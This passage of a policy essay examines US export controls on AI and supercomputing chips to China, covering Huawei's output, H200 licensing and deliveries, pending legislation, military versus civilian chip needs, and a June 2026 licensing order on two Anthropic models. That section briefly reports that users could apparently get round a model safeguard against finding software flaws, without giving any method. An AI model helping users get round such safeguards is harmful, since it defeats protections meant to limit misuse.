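The listing probably did not cause this. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, points out that TaihuLight was already due to get its new ShenWei processors. Its predecessor had used a third-generation ShenWei chip in 2011. The listing also didn't cover the designers of the new processor, which was China's best domestic one at the time. CIO's *China builds world's fastest supercomputer without U.S. chips* credits it to the Jiangnan laboratory in Wuxi. The United States did not list the laboratory until 2019, though a PLA research institute owned it, according to the Federal Register's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List*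 (2019).

The clearest effect was on Tianhe-2. Observers had expected NUDT to upgrade it with newer Intel accelerators, which Feldman thought would probably have brought it to around 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight appeared. Instead, NUDT used its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000. HPCwire (2017) reported that the upgrade was a quarter complete in September 2017, with full operation expected that November. Jack Dongarra, who helps compile the TOP500 ranking, wrote that NUDT had taken about two years to design and introduce the Matrix-2000, and that it roughly matched Intel's product at the time.

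Even here, NUDT may already have had a project under way, which the listing then made urgent. The director of the Guangzhou centre showed most of the new design at a conference in 2015, only months after the listing, and large chips usually take years to develop.

The two-year delay probably had little effect on simulation. The upgrade raised Tianhe-2's rated peak from 54.9 to about 95 petaflops, a factor of 1.7. That would let a three-dimensional code make its cells only about 13% narrower, because halving their width takes sixteen times as much computing. Waiting two years for this would be an inconvenience for a weapons designer, though being able to do 1.7 times as many routine runs might matter more. According to the Federal Register, NUDT also kept buying American goods under another name, using four addresses that were not on the list.

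TaihuLight had weaknesses, especially its small, slow memory, but Dongarra concluded that it was "not just a stunt machine". Two scientific programs sustained 30 to 40 petaflops on it, which at least matches the rated peak of the Crossroads supercomputer at Los Alamos.

The United States later extended the restrictions to several more supercomputing centres, including those in Wuxi and Shenzhen (Federal Register, 2021). Five years later, Shenzhen's LineShine became the second leading FP64 machine that China had built without American GPUs. China has had much less success with AI chips, partly because it needs millions of them, while TaihuLight needed about 41,000 processors.

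### How many AI chips China makes

Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei, China's largest AI chipmaker, will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. To compare companies, Epoch adds up the Total Processing Performance (TPP) of each company's chips and expresses the total as a number of H100s.

| 2026 estimates | Huawei | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
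| The same output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| FP4 speed of one leading chip | 2 petaflops (Ascend 950DT) | 13.5 petaflops (B300) |
| Memory bandwidth of that chip | 4 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second |

Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of NVIDIA's, or at most 6% at the edges of Epoch's uncertainty range. The real gap may be wider, because Huawei's less mature software leaves more of each chip's speed unused.

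The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory instead. Another 430,000 depend on stockpiled Samsung memory or smuggled supplies, and Epoch expects that stock to run out this year. Only about 240,000 would have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had only domestic supply, its output could stay near 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028.

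These estimates come from a model of the supply chain, not from Huawei's accounts, and forecasts of Chinese output have been wrong before. In December 2025, McGuire projected in his middle scenario that Huawei would make one million chips in 2026, a third fewer than Epoch now expects. Yet he put Huawei's output at under 3% of NVIDIA's, close to Epoch's figure, because NVIDIA was growing quickly too.

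Inside China, Huawei looks much stronger. Its shipments there rose from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 a year later, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in Baptista and Pan (2026), *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. That gave Huawei 28% of the market by number of chips. NVIDIA's shipments fell 44% to 678,000, or 34% of the market. (Huang has said that NVIDIA's share was zero, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reports. IDC didn't say which NVIDIA products it had counted, or whether smuggled chips were among them.)

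The growth supports the claim that controls create customers for Huawei. But Beijing also makes companies seek approval before they import NVIDIA chips, so American rules are only part of the explanation. Supply also limits Huawei more than demand does. If memory limits how many chips it can build, and companies buy all of them, H200 imports would go to buyers who were still waiting and take few sales from Huawei. Trump's argument would then fail in the short run, but it could still hold over several years, because investors may hesitate to fund new factories if they expect American chips to take the market.

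### H200s approved, H200s delivered

Chinese officials took that longer-term risk seriously. They held emergency meetings after Trump's announcement, and one proposal would have made companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

On the American side, BIS approved large numbers of chips under its January 2026 policy, but deliveries lagged far behind.

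| Stage | H200s and similar AMD chips | When |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Approved by the United States | about 879,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Delivered | no H200s | by May 2026 |
| Delivered | "very few" H200s | by mid-July 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 H200s | reported in November 2026 |

The first two rows come from licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November, as described in Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies. Together they account for 31% of the approved chips, which McGuire called "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips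 To China* (2026). The list is evidence that the Pentagon sees a military connection, but it doesn't show that these chips would have been used for military work.

Mathur (2026) notes in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that the records list the major orders as approved but "not shipped". In July, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. Sales of this generation of chips then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, or roughly 80,000 chips at $30,000 each.

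By then Beijing had become the main obstacle. Two people described the stockpile in Hong Kong to Reuters, whose report CNA published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, but the government had not approved large-scale imports. An earlier report suggested that it might allow fewer than 200,000 in total, for training only, because it wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference.

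The stockpile figure is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's accounts. At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the licensed sales NVIDIA reported for the quarter. NVIDIA may not yet have counted most of the chips as sold, or the anonymous estimate may be too high.

On 17 November NVIDIA said it was no longer shipping these chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Political pressure may have contributed, since the announcement came a week after Huang's temporary removal as chief executive and a day after the new rule on remote access to chips. Weak market access could also explain the halt.

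Beijing's behaviour is a problem for both American camps. McGuire had argued that China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a tactic to win permission for better chips. Washington then gave permission, but Beijing still blocked most of the imports. Trump's policy also fell short, because it could make Chinese companies dependent on American hardware only if Beijing let them buy it. Chinese officials seem to share Trump's belief that imports would weaken China's chipmakers, and to have limited imports for that reason.

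Companies meanwhile looked for other American products. Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. These cards are weaker and comply with the export rules.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress may soon limit which AI chip sales an administration can approve. The AI Overwatch Act, as Representative Brian Mast introduced it, would require the government to notify Congress before AI chips go to China and other adversaries, and would let Congress block the sales, a process similar to its review of major arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, Roll Call (2026) reported. The committee's version would also ban sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House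 Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

The bill is in the same annual defence package as the Chip Security Act and a bill on chipmaking tools. It too was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips, along with limits on Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. The White House had supplied some of the language on remote use but had not endorsed the three bills by early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

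A Blackwell ban would change little at first, because the administration already refuses to allow those sales. It would mainly stop a president from offering Blackwells to Beijing in trade talks. The ban would not by itself cover the H200, which is a generation older. To stop H200 sales, Congress would have to use the power to block individual sales, if the final text keeps that power.

### Less AI, but fewer weapons?

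Several kinds of evidence show that controls have reduced China's AI capacity. DeepSeek has repeatedly said that access to computing power is its biggest constraint, according to McGuire. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China cost over 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times its price a year earlier. When the United States restricted remote access in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Beijing's import limits also raise prices, but DeepSeek had complained of a shortage before H200 sales began.

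Chinese developers also appear to get around the controls. The Indian Express describes research that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that the models were trained on Blackwell chips. The patterns can show which type of chip was used but not where it was, so the developers could have used smuggled chips in China or rented ones in Malaysia.

There is much less evidence about weapons. WireScreen's records suggest that the PLA took about a year to adapt its purchasing, and the 2015 listing probably delayed an upgrade to a supercomputer that BIS linked to nuclear work. Both are delays in getting computers. To show that a weapon was delayed, one would need evidence that its designers were waiting for those computers, and that tests, materials or factories would not have held the project up anyway. China publishes no such information. Allen's claim that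 chips have reached military researchers is a reason to worry about what the controls fail to stop, but it doesn't establish what the researchers achieved with the chips or would have failed to achieve without them.

Because of secrecy, chip controls could slow weapons programmes without leaving public evidence. American intelligence agencies may know more than they can publish, so having little public evidence is a poor reason to conclude that the controls have no effect.

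### A military that needs 1% of the chips

A national chip shortage need not leave the armed forces short. Suppose a country could have 4 million H100-class chips a year with imports and 1 million without them. These totals roughly match China's supply with and without the 3 million H200s a year that McGuire's scenario adds to Huawei's output. Suppose also that the country's military needs 40,000 chips and can take them before anyone else.

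with imports: 40,000 ÷ 4,000,000 = 1%

without imports: 40,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 4%

Suppose a country would have 4 million chips with imports and 1 million without them, and its military takes the 40,000 it needs before civilians get any. Losing imports would leave the military's supply unchanged but cut the civilian supply from 3.96 million to 960,000, a loss of 76%. The military would run short only if it needed more than 1 million chips, a quarter of the country's supply with imports.

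Forty thousand chips is a generous estimate of what the known uses need, even including the 900 H100s that would match Crossroads. Chang Guang's 16 A800s have about the same total TPP as ten Ascend 950s. On paper, Huawei's average daily output in 2026 would be enough for more than 400 clusters of that size.

The reasoning fails if the military doesn't have first claim on chips. The PLA units bought from resellers, and their tenders sometimes failed, so they evidently could not take hardware from Tencent whenever they wanted. Beijing could order companies to hand over chips in an emergency, but doing so in peacetime would interrupt their work and discourage them from buying more.

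The chips also have to suit the job. H100-equivalents measure AI arithmetic, so a million of them could provide very little of the double-precision (FP64) speed that a weapons laboratory needs. A military unit whose code depends on CUDA may need NVIDIA chips specifically.

Priority access to chips helps a military least when it relies on civilian companies to train its models. Suppose the largest AI company gets 10% of the country's chips, which gives it 400,000 for a training run with imports and 100,000 without them. Without imports, it can put only a quarter as much computing into its model in the same number of months, so the army that later copies the model gets a weaker one. The army could still take its full 40,000 chips, but they would not be enough to train the model that the company would have made with imports. This is probably the best argument that restricting a whole economy's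 chip supply can weaken its military, and it applies mainly to very large general-purpose models.

Military demand could also grow. A military that ran AI agents for every headquarters, warship and intelligence office might want 30% of the country's potential supply, or 1.2 million chips in this example. Without imports, the country would not have that many even if civilians got none.

### The civilian cost

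In the example above, civilians would have received 99% of the 4 million chips, and the entire shortage of 3 million chips falls on them. Any benefit to US security therefore has to justify the loss of much civilian work.

Lost research is hard to measure because nobody records the experiments that scientists couldn't run. The 2015 listing suggests how broadly a control can apply even when the concern behind it is narrow. BIS was worried about nuclear simulation, but it required licences for everything sent to three national supercomputing centres, including one with an address at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou. Such centres serve many kinds of user, and the work planned for TaihuLight, a supercomputer at a similar centre in Wuxi, included climate and weather modelling, life sciences and advanced manufacturing. Chip shortages at companies that publish their models, such as DeepSeek,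 can also affect people in other countries who use those models for free.

Lost revenue is easier to count, though revenue share alone can mislead. China's share of NVIDIA's revenue fell from 26% in 2021 to 7.6% in the first nine months of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025). But annual sales to China rose from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $17.1 billion in 2024. The share fell because sales elsewhere grew much faster.

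Forecasts for the remote-access rule show the same difficulty. According to UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China*, the investment bank Jefferies estimated the rule could cut NVIDIA's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, while Kress expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for chips. Both could be right about the part they measured, because as long as NVIDIA can sell everything it makes, a chip withheld from one customer goes to the next. NVIDIA would lose revenue if demand weakens, or if customers in Singapore or Malaysia have moved to another supplier by then. The former congressman's warning about satellites applies to this longer-term risk, since he argues that overseas sales pay for the research behind the next generation of chips.

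Strained alliances could weaken the controls. Restrictions on tools from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan help limit Huawei's output. The Match Act, the third bill in the defence package, would have US officials negotiate further limits with allies, then apply them to foreign companies even if the allies did not agree. According to Eastland, an earlier draft banned toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China, but lawmakers softened it to require US permission instead. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Dutch and Japanese companies would bear much of the cost of a policy that Washington designed, and their governments might be less willing to cooperate next time.

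### Controlling the model instead

If a military wants a finished model, a government could restrict the model instead of the chips. The United States tried this in June 2026 with Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models that are very good at finding security flaws in software.

On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The government believed that users could get round a safeguard meant to stop them using Fable to find such flaws. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Anthropic replied that the method for getting round the safeguard had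 revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners, but only for Mythos. He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June (Frenkel and Swanson, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

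A control on a hosted model, which customers use over the internet, takes effect much faster than a control on chips. Anthropic cut off every user on the day of the order, while A100s that reached China before 2022 can keep running for years. The order also did not affect the hospitals and universities that were using similar chips for other work.

But it cut every legitimate customer off from the two models for more than two weeks, and nobody has published evidence that a foreign intelligence service was using them that June. Limiting access to trusted partners is less drastic, but someone still has to decide which customers to trust, and a hostile intelligence service can work through a front company, just as a chip buyer can.

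The legal basis is also uncertain. Export control specialists told Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote access, which is how most people use such models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that treating a model as a controlled item is novel, and so is treating access to it as an export. Congress could settle the question with a new law, as it could for remote access to chips.

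A US order can't recall a model whose weights are already public, such as DeepSeek's, or reach small military models, which never pass through an American company. It also wouldn't affect a laboratory that uses its chips for simulation. Model controls are most useful for the few leading systems that American companies keep on their own servers, where they can watch for misuse. The agreement that ended the June restrictions relied on this monitoring. Anthropic promised to look for security risks in its models and to tell the government about any malicious activity it found.
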